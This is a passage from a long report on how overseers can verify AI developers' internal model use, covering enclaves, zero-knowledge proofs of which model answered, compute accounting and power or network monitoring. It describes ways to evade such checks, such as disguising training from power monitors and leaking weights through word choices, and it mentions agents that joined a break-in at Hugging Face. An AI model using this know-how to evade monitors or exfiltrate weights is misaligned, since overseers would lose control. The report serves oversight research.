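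An audit can follow this advice more easily than a public service can, because it needs only a few machines for a few days. The two sides can lock the machines in a room, seal the cases and watch them. The choice of room depends on whose secret matters more. In the developer's building, the auditor never gets near the memory chips, so the weights stay fairly safe even if the enclave fails, but the auditor's questions and the integrity of the result are at risk. In a government building, the questions and the result are safer, but a broken enclave could expose the developer's weights. A neutral host can reduce both risks, but both sides must be able to inspect its security.

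Even on good hardware, an attestation can miss weaknesses if it leaves something out. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that unrecorded settings were a major source of weaknesses. A setting that turns off a safety filter could go unnoticed in the same way. An attestation can also miss changes made after start-up. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own surroundings, the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would stop, but this would happen only if something kept checking the software after it had loaded.

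### Depending on the chip maker

Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a machine that doesn't exist. Gloria Z considers this the hardest problem with enclaves, at least for treaties between states, where a government might pressure a domestic chip maker.

The danger is smaller in a commercial audit, because a manufacturer caught forging one signature would lose the trust of every customer who relies on its enclaves, and no single audit is likely to be worth that. But this reasoning depends on the chip maker being a separate company. Google designs its own AI chips, and if it ran an audit on them, it would be the developer, the operator and at least one of the chip makers. The auditor would then have little reason to treat those roles as independent.

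Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across several parties by requiring more than one key. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders examine the security components, although they would still have to trust the factory that makes them. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware.

Gloria Z thinks most of the other weaknesses can be fixed with enough effort and openness. That seems plausible for each individual flaw, but researchers keep finding new ones, which is a reason to treat an enclave as one barrier among several. An auditor should also record the versions of all the software and hardware involved, so that people can tell which past results a newly discovered flaw affects.

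### When the test turns up a surprise

Suppose a lie detector running in an enclave flags 40 of the 2,000 replies. An auditor working on the premises could read the 40, try variations and ask an engineer about anything odd. In the enclave, each follow-up may need new code that both sides have to approve. A test fixed in advance works well for the question it was written for, but it is poorly suited to following up on anything else. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, could ask OpenAI for more transcripts.

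Part of the answer is for both sides to approve a set of tools instead of a single test. Once they accept the instrumentation interface, the auditor can combine its functions freely during a session, as long as the total data exported stays below the cap. A mock version of the model also helps. Trask and colleagues let each side provide one so that the other can debug its code before the real session.

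A more ambitious idea is to put an AI auditor in the enclave. *Auditor in a box* discusses replacing a trusted human intermediary with a trusted language model in a protected machine. The model could read confidential material, follow up on what it finds and send out only a short verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) develops a similar system, which can catch the kind of discrepancy that a fixed test would miss. In one example, a summary claimed there was proof that something worked, but the AI found no build outputs or execution logs to prove it.

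The AI auditor can also be wrong, and a human who isn't allowed to see the evidence can't correct it. When METR doubted its AI readers at OpenAI, it could open the transcripts and check. A developer could also plant text in its files to mislead the AI. Before relying on the AI, auditors should measure its errors on material they are allowed to read, some of it deliberately misleading. Even then, an overseer would be wise to use its verdicts mainly to decide where to send a person.

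### Checking internal use through an enclave

Of the seven questions about internal use, the one about monitoring fits an enclave best. The developer could load its monitor, and the auditor could load transcripts of misbehaving agents that the developer has never seen. The enclave would return the share of cases the monitor caught and its false alarm rate. The developer could not tune the monitor to these examples, and the auditor would not learn how to evade it.

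Such a test measures only how well a monitor works when it is on, so it would not have exposed the monitoring gap behind the Hugging Face break-in.

If the developer also ran its internal agents in enclaves, attestation could show whether the monitor is on. The attested software would include the monitor and keep a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Gloria Z proposes a similar design for AI services, in which the software records the computing used in every run and regularly adds a summary to such a log. An auditor could then verify that the monitor was part of the system, which model was running and how much computing it used, without reading any of the agents' work.

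Company records could also go into an enclave. An agreed program could search permission settings and report how many agents can reach the weights, or search activity logs and report how working time is split between writing code and training other models. The developer would reveal a few totals instead of customer data and research plans. This would remove much of the excuse for refusing to share these records, but the program could count only the records the developer had loaded.

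Likewise, an attestation covers only the model that ran inside one enclave. Gloria Z points out that the operator of the physical machine could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, without changing the first one's attestation. The developer may also have thousands of other machines, and an auditor would have to account for all of their computing before concluding that no other model was running.

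## Zero-knowledge proofs of which model answered: FlashProve

An enclave protects both sides' secrets only as long as the hardware works and its maker is honest. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer sends a proof file with an answer, and anyone with an ordinary computer can use it to check that the answer matches a particular set of weights without seeing them.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs of which model answered, for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that a user can't tell whether an answer comes from the model the developer names, from a cheaper one that a routing service has swapped in, or from an attacker who has tampered with the text. Auditors who test a model in March likewise have no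 way of knowing whether the company is still using it in April.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 4. A user sends two numbers, and the model multiplies the first by 3, multiplies the second by 4, and adds the results. The developer wants to prove that an answer is correct without revealing the weights.

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16, with the weights as the exponents. These two numbers are the commitment.
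2. **Answer.** The user sends 2 and 1. The model's answer is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.
3. **Check.** The user raises each published number to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results: 8² × 16¹ = 1,024. This equals 2¹⁰, so 10 is the right answer. If the developer had secretly used the weights 3 and 5, the answer would have been 11, but 2¹¹ is 2,048 and the check would have failed.

Anyone can see that 8 is 2³, so real systems of this kind work with remainders after division by a very large prime number. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from such a remainder. But a weight stored in four bits has only 16 possible values, and a thief could try them all. The developer therefore mixes a secret random number into each published value, and sends a combination of these random numbers with each answer so that the check still works.

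Although the check hides the weights, a user may still be able to work them out from the answers. Two answers to well-chosen questions give the user two equations with two unknowns, which is enough to find the 3 and the 4. A language model has far too many weights to recover them all this way, though the 2024 attack on output probabilities recovered a model's last layer by similar means.

In the example, a model with the weights 5 and 0 would also have answered 10, and its answer would have passed. The check therefore shows an auditor what the committed weights give for this input, but not which weights the developer's computer used.

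### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers want a proof system to have three properties. Completeness means an honest developer can always convince the checker of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest developer has practically no chance of convincing the checker of a false one. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A proof system is complete if it never fails to prove a true statement. This is separate from whether an audit is complete, meaning that the auditor saw everything relevant. A developer could have a complete proof system and use it on only one answer in a million.

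*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from MoonMath.ai whose proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some numbers calculated from the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights of a closed model. Solberg therefore recommends the present version for models whose weights are already public. An auditor who wanted only 300 proofs would stay far below that number, but the developer would have to count everybody's proofs together, much as it would have to count all the exports from an enclave.

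### How a proof can cover a large model

A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, along with steps that are not simple sums. Checking them one by one would take longer than running the model. FlashProve therefore uses error-correcting codes and hash functions (the functions that produce fingerprints of files) instead of the powers in the example. In simplified form, systems of this type work as follows:

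1. After the model has answered, a program called the prover goes through the calculation again and records the intermediate results.
2. The prover treats these numbers as points on a curve and adds many more points from the same curve. Two different curves of this type can meet in only a limited number of places, so one false number changes a large share of the extended record.
3. The prover takes a fingerprint of the extended record. This fingerprint determines which positions the prover has to open, so the developer can't know them before it has settled on the record.
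4. A second program, the verifier, checks that the opened numbers fit together and fit the commitment to the weights. Random masking prevents them from revealing anything about the weights.

If a false record is wrong in half of its positions, the chance that 100 random checks all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The full analysis is more complicated, but this is why a short check can give strong assurance about a very long calculation.

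### From small models to 400 billion parameters

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024), an early paper on using these proofs in audits, shows how a developer could prove a model's score on a test, and how a user could later demand proof that an answer came from the weights that were tested. An auditor would want both proofs, but the paper demonstrates them only on small models, including image-recognition networks and transformers (the type of network behind language models).

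Work on language models followed quickly. Solberg cites a 2024 system that handled models with up to 13 billion parameters and took less than 15 minutes per answer. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues wanted to catch providers that secretly use a smaller model to save money. Solberg reports that their system proves an answer from the tiny GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, used proofs that confirm other proofs, which can keep the final proof small.

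Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from institutions including EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has published, so the test put no secrets at risk. Each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and the proof has to cover only those. The measurements below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

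| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million or so requests |
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times |

Constantin reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster, although the hardware may have differed.

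The proving speed is for a batch of 24 requests, which takes almost four minutes. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for a full request. This is too slow for a user who wants proof before acting on an answer, but an auditor reviewing last month's records can wait.

Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the figure of 70 to 95 times is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads text all at once. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than reading does, so the multiple is probably lower for requests with long answers.

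Each batch of proofs uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights, so the commitment works for only a limited number of batches. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. After that the developer has to publish a new commitment, and an auditor would want evidence that it covers the same weights as the old one.

### What Anthropic's team formally verified

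Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin explains that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The checked theorems state that the protocol has proof completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

A theorem about a protocol does not guarantee that the software follows the protocol. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence but not a proof. Pogorelec says the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and check that they mean what the paper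 claims.

No part of the prover has been formally verified. This is mostly a risk for the developer rather than the auditor, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it might leave out some of the masking and so leak information about the weights. A developer of a closed model would be wise to have specialists examine the prover before using it.

### What one proof leaves out

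FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words. Internal agents often make far longer requests, because they read code, documents and the output of their tools. The work of proving a request grows faster than its length, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Solberg's system proved 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in under seven minutes, though the proof was not zero-knowledge. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window in August 2026, but that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

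FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one a developer would normally run. Chips usually calculate with rounded (floating-point) numbers, so a model can give slightly different results each time it runs on the same input, depending for example on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

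Solberg reports that FlashProve's top-ranked next token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token answer would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching at every position (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009), assuming that mismatches are independent. An honest developer would therefore fail a check that required an exact match almost every time, unless the developer was already serving the whole-number version.

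That might be acceptable. Solberg wrote software to serve a whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model. The software generated answers slightly faster than a common 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32. But a developer would still have to rebuild its production software to meet the proof's requirements.

Song objects to this and proposes leaving the production software unchanged. The developer commits to the real floating-point model and proves that a random sample of its calculations falls within the expected rounding error. This gives weaker assurance, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. Song's complete tests also used much smaller models, and part of the zero-knowledge argument for the fastest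 version is unfinished.

According to Solberg, a default FlashProve proof covers a single token and shows that it is the model's most likely choice after the preceding text. This check assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, but models usually choose each token with some randomness. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy decoding. FlashProve doesn't check whether the provider made the random choices fairly, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were a complete, shorter one.

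The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second can mislead, because most of those tokens are context. With the default setting and full requests, the prover finishes about one proof every nine seconds, and each proof checks one token.

### Checking a sample of the log

An auditor doesn't need a proof for every answer. Suppose a developer says that all its internal agents run on a model the auditor has tested, but 1% of the answers in its log came from another model. The auditor picks 300 answers at random and asks for a proof of each. The chance that none of them came from the other model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor will find at least one with probability

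*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.*

The size of the log makes almost no difference. A sample of 300 works as well for a billion answers as for a million. The number of checks depends instead on how rare the substitutions are:

| Share of answers from another model | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 answers in about 50 minutes, if they all fit in the window. A developer that preferred continuous checking could prove whole answers chosen at random, amounting to one token in a thousand. Since proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, this would add roughly 7 to 9.5% to the developer's total GPU time. A company that runs its models on 100,000 GPUs would need another 7,000 to 9,500, so a fixed sample of 300 answers is much more attractive.

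The 95% figure depends on several assumptions. One is that the developer fixes the contents of the log before it learns which answers the auditor will pick, which it can do by giving the auditor a fingerprint of the whole file. Otherwise, the developer could delete answers that came from another model or replace them with answers from the approved one.

The developer must also have no influence over the draw. A sample of 300 misses all the substitutions about once in 20 tries, so a developer that could secretly redraw would soon get a sample with no substitutions in it. Song's design has this problem because the provider's own software derives the sample from a fingerprint. To be safe against a provider that makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, the design takes 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations, even to catch a provider that gets half of the work wrong. If the provider couldn't repeat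 the draw, five samples from a group would give a 97% chance of catching it. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the random numbers after the log is fixed.

Each check also has to be sound, but FlashProve's default setting can miss a substituted model because different models often choose the same next token. If the substitute agrees with the approved model 70% of the time, a proof of one token will catch a substituted answer only 30% of the time. Even perfect cryptography can't catch the rest, because the statement it proves is true whenever the tokens match. The chance of finding a substitution in 300 checks then falls from 95% to about 59%, and the auditor needs about 1,000 checks to get back to 95%. Checking whole replies should help a good deal, but calculating the actual detection rate requires measuring how often the looser standard accepts another model's text.

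Finally, the two sides have to agree on what happens when the developer can't produce a proof. An auditor who accepts excuses lets a dishonest developer offer one for every substituted answer, but an auditor who counts every missing proof as a substitution will mistake rounding differences for fraud. Song adds that missing proofs can leak information, since whether a proof succeeds may depend on hidden values inside the model.

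Even under ideal conditions, sampling finds common substitutions but misses rare ones. If one answer in a million came from an unapproved model that was copying weights, a sample of 300 answers would have a 0.03% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore check every answer from the agents with the most dangerous permissions and sample the rest.

An evaluator on the developer's premises, or a program in an enclave, can also check the same sample with less computation than a proof, by running the logged prompts through the model again and comparing the results. This takes about as much computation as ordinary use. Song notes that this kind of check works well for someone who has the weights, the full text and the random numbers used to generate the answer. So I doubt proofs are worth the extra computation where an auditor already has trusted access to the model. They are more useful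 when nobody can agree on a person or machine to trust, or when the public should be able to check the result.

### Computing on two parties' secrets

FlashProve hides the developer's weights but doesn't hide the auditor's questions from the developer. Secure multi-party computation can hide both without special hardware. Each party splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking pieces and gives one to the other party. For example, the developer could split a weight of 3 into 10 and −7, keep the 10 and send the −7. The auditor can't work out the 3 from the −7 alone. The parties then run the model on their pieces and combine only the final results.

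Each party can add its own pieces without contacting the other, but multiplication requires them to exchange messages, and running a language model involves constant multiplication. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that the method adds significant overhead, much of it from communication. The basic method also doesn't establish that the developer entered the right weights, so the auditor would still need a commitment to the right weights and a way to check the entered ones against it. For a large model and a secret set of test questions, an enclave is more practical for now.

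### What a proof would settle for an auditor

With a better version of FlashProve, an auditor could test a model in March and ask for proofs with the test answers, tying the results to one commitment. In April, the auditor could sample the answers that employees and agents had received and check them against the same commitment. If they passed, the auditor would have good evidence that the model in use was the one it had tested. The Banbury reviewers struggled to establish this kind of match for Huawei's software.

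*AViD Workshop 2026*, published by FAR.AI, reports that participants gave this use considerable attention and that it appears technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want these proofs, which could reveal that an insider or attacker had tampered with a deployed model.

The auditor would presumably have to see the prompts and answers to check the proofs, and a developer might object to sharing them, as it might with other internal records. The verifier could run in an enclave and release only the number of failures, but then the auditor would again depend on the enclave's hardware.

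A valid proof also doesn't answer most of the seven questions about internal use. Suppose the proof shows that the approved model wrote a command to copy a file of weights. The auditor still doesn't know who asked for the copy, whether the agent had permission to make it, or whether the command ran. A proof doesn't show that the model is safe, either. If the tests in March missed a dangerous behavior, the proofs in April would still be valid, because they confirm only that the company is using the model that was tested.

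Proofs might be more useful for the question about monitoring. Many monitors are themselves AI models, so a developer could commit to a monitor's weights and prove its verdicts on a random sample of agent transcripts. This would show that the monitor gives those verdicts, but not that anyone ran it at the time. A developer whose monitor had been off for a month could run it over the old transcripts and prove every result. To rule this out, the developer would have to send the auditor a fingerprint of the day's verdicts every evening. The transcripts are also far too long for FlashProve at present.

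Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. The proof alone can't establish this, because it only links an answer to a prompt and a set of weights, and any suitable computer could have generated the proof. Like an enclave's attestation, it also doesn't cover unlogged work on other chips, so an overseer would still have to account for all of the provider's computing power.

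## Accounting for all the computing a developer uses

Enclaves and proofs can tie a known run to a particular model, but neither reveals a run that the developer never declared. An overseer might still rule out a large hidden run through compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). The overseer adds up the computing behind all the work a developer has declared and backed with evidence, subtracts it from what the developer's chips could have done, and checks whether enough is left over for a forbidden training run. This doesn't require reading anyone's prompts, data or weights.

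Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into three tasks: checking that declared work is what the developer says it is, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no data centre is missing from the list. They are writing about treaties between states, but an overseer of a single company faces the same tasks. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in chips, taps on networks, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

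### One month's budget

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). The chips perform

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.*

If the developer's log covers 95% of this computing, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations are missing, half of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. A developer that continuously hid 5% of its computing would hide 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. The log would have to cover more than 99.2% of a year's computing to keep the missing operations below that threshold.

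Even with a complete log, the overseer needs to know how heavily the chips were used. During training, chips often repeat operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim repetition that never happened and use the time for something else.

| Error in the accounts | Operations unaccounted for in 30 days |
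|---|---|
| 1% of the log is missing | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 5% of the log is missing | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips ran at 45% of capacity and the overseer assumes 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The developer falsely puts a third of the operations down to repetition | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

The last two errors are the largest, and better bookkeeping alone won't fix them. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to estimate the best achievable utilisation for a given job. METR also found that some developers track their internal computing more thoroughly than others.

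### Shavit's snapshots

Much of this work goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from 2022. Shavit wanted large training runs to leave traces on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory and saves a fingerprint of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in fake weights beforehand.
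2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. The two sides re-run a few segments of the transcript on a small "trusted cluster", which has no connection to the outside. The inspectors learn whether the results match, and can run agreed checks on the data without seeing it.

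A large run occupies many chips, so a modest sample of chips is likely to include one of them. Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run well beyond 10²⁵ operations. Sixty are enough for a run more than ten times as large. Covering ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

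This was only a design, and its hardest part was unsolved. A developer might construct a false transcript that ends at the right weights, and researchers had already fooled the earlier checking method on which Shavit built. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the built-in software could not reliably distinguish from training. Shavit therefore expected to exempt some chips at first, but exempting 5% of them would recreate the 5% gap.

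### Running part of the work again

Newer methods refine the re-running step. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides a run into short segments and publishes a fingerprint of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. After that, a random draw picks the segments a checker will re-run, and the trainer can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026) also re-runs stretches of training between checkpoints the trainer has committed to.

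The amount of extra computing depends on the size of the sample. Re-running 300 segments out of 100,000 adds only 0.3% to the computing used. That sample is as informative as 300 answers from a log. Verification also requires building trusted clusters and storing checkpoints, which may take up terabytes each. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. For the developer in the example, 1% is 1,000 chips.

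Rounding differences complicate the re-running of a model's answers, as they do zero-knowledge proofs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different outputs. Their solution is for the provider and the checker to share the random numbers used to choose each token. The checker feeds the finished reply through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. Each candidate token gets a total, which is the model's score for it plus its share of the randomness. The measure of suspicion is then

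*the total of the checker's choice − the total of the token the provider reported.*

This score is zero when the two agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. Averaging it over many tokens distinguishes harmless rounding from a changed model. In tests on open models, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the weights to four bits. A slight change in the randomness setting was harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The code is public and works with vLLM, a common program for running models. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can typically read a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

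Checking logged answers against a copy of the model makes it hard for a developer to hide a training run by filling its log with invented answers. The developer could still log one genuine answer a thousand times, so the auditor has to look for duplicates. The developer of a closed model would want the checker's copy to stay on a trusted cluster or in an enclave.

### Receipts and power meters

Re-running declared work shows that it is genuine, but not what else the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that would sign a receipt for each job. Other processors could combine the receipts into claims about a whole workload. This too is only a design, and a developer might get around it by doing uncounted computing beforehand and bringing in the results as inputs, for example in a file labelled "training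 data". *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of use in a chip's timing and memory behaviour, without trusting its built-in software. These signs are statistical and don't give a count of operations.

A meter on the power cable can miss hidden computing. It seems simpler, since every operation uses energy and the developer can't forge the reading, but the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. An operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden operation in a simpler 8-bit format added as little as 0.51. The overseer has to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, so a developer that arranges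 to use only 1.10 has 1.09 left over, enough for two hidden operations.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that is left. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast, then

*hidden work ≤ 2 × (1 − h).*

In the worst case, *h* is 0.42, and a power meter can't exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. That limit is theoretical, but in a trial Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work.

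The limit falls to 0.34 if the overseer can re-run the declared work and measure its energy use. The overseer must also know the chip's clock speed, which no method now in use can establish from outside. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059. At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵, still above the EU threshold. The comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips using the chips' own energy counters and don't extend the limit to a data centre, but it is enough to show that a power meter is a poor way to count operations.

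### Is it really customer service?

A developer could falsify the accounts by logging every operation but labelling a secret training run "customer service". Power readings are more useful for catching this, because training draws power in a recognisable pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The main clue was a dip in power draw at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the weights. Mixing small updates into long stretches of ordinary answering reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised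 this to at least 98%. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by training a monitor to recognize the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. The experiment used one chip and a tiny model.

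The monitor's weak point is the recording it learns from, because the developer controls the chip during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run disguised training themselves to check that the alarm still works. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor reacted just as strongly to harmless non-AI calculations.

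Detecting AI training from a whole data centre's power use has so far been tested only in simulation. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised simulated runs. With the most effective disguise, up to 13% of runs went undetected over a whole day, but in small-scale tests that disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Any other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

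These methods could separate conventional training from answering queries fairly well. Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder, because much of it consists of a model producing attempts, which looks like answering queries. A power meter cannot separate serving customers from internal research when both use the same model, because the chips do the same calculations for a customer's question as for an engineer's. To tell them apart, an overseer needs account records and some way to check them against the traffic that reached customers.

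### Taps and limits on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that fingerprints everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer stores the traffic, and the overseer receives only the fingerprints. The overseer later picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it. A glass splitter on the overseer's line gives the developer a copy of the signal, so the developer can check that only fingerprints get out.

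They have not built the hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Even if the overseer checks the answers by re-running them, rounding leaves some freedom in the choice of words, which can leak about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

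Internal use poses a more basic problem, because the tap guards only against results leaving the building. A hidden model that helps design the next training run can do most of its work inside the data centre and may need to send out only a few pages of advice.

A simpler option is to limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so slow connections would make a big training run impractical but leave the chips useful for serving customers. As Gloria Z points out, a cable's capacity is a physical limit that holds even if the security software fails. Over a line that carries one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days. A developer could accept slow internal connections at sites it has declared for serving customers only, but hardly in the data centres where it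 trains its models.

### Cloud providers as witnesses

When a developer rents computing, the cloud provider keeps its own records, for billing, of which machines each customer had available and for how long. An overseer could compare the invoices with the developer's log without installing new equipment, and would get a capacity figure that did not come from the developer.

A cloud provider's invoice for a thousand chips for a month doesn't show how hard the chips worked or what they ran, and an enclave is meant to hide the work from the provider. A developer may also rent from several companies, so somebody would have to add up the figures. A company such as Google, which develops models and runs its own cloud, can't independently verify its own use.

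### Chips that are not on the list

None of these checks finds a data centre the overseer doesn't know about. Shavit proposed registering every advanced AI chip at the factory and recording each sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips, so a count could start there, but it would miss the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold. Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it. An overseer auditing a single company could also examine its chip purchases and electricity contracts, where a large secret site would be hard to hide.

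### What the totals say about internal use

Compute accounting is the most direct way to find out how much computing a developer's models use. It also gives an overseer some evidence that the log is complete, because a log that explains nearly all the capacity leaves little room for another large training run. It can't provide a full list of the models in use, because removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes so little computing that it would fit within the smallest gap in the table above. The totals could be split into training and answering, but they don't cover permissions or monitoring, and they measure only one of the inputs that determine the speed of research.

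They also reveal little about what the computing is for. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each wrote 100 tokens per second and one chip could produce 2,000, the group would have needed about 35 of the 100,000 chips in the example. OpenAI had also launched the agents itself for a planned test, so even a perfect log would have shown their computing as accounted for.

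## Access that laws and audit standards require

An overseer can count a developer's computing, read its records or test its models only if the developer consents or a law requires it to give access. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and OpenAI wrote strict limits into its agreements with its assessors. European Union officials can now demand access that is in some respects deeper than either company has offered, but lawyers disagree about whether their powers cover models that a company uses only internally. California's law clearly covers internal use, but it gives the state only the developer's own summaries on that subject.

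### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, and adds duties for those capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had the power to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026.

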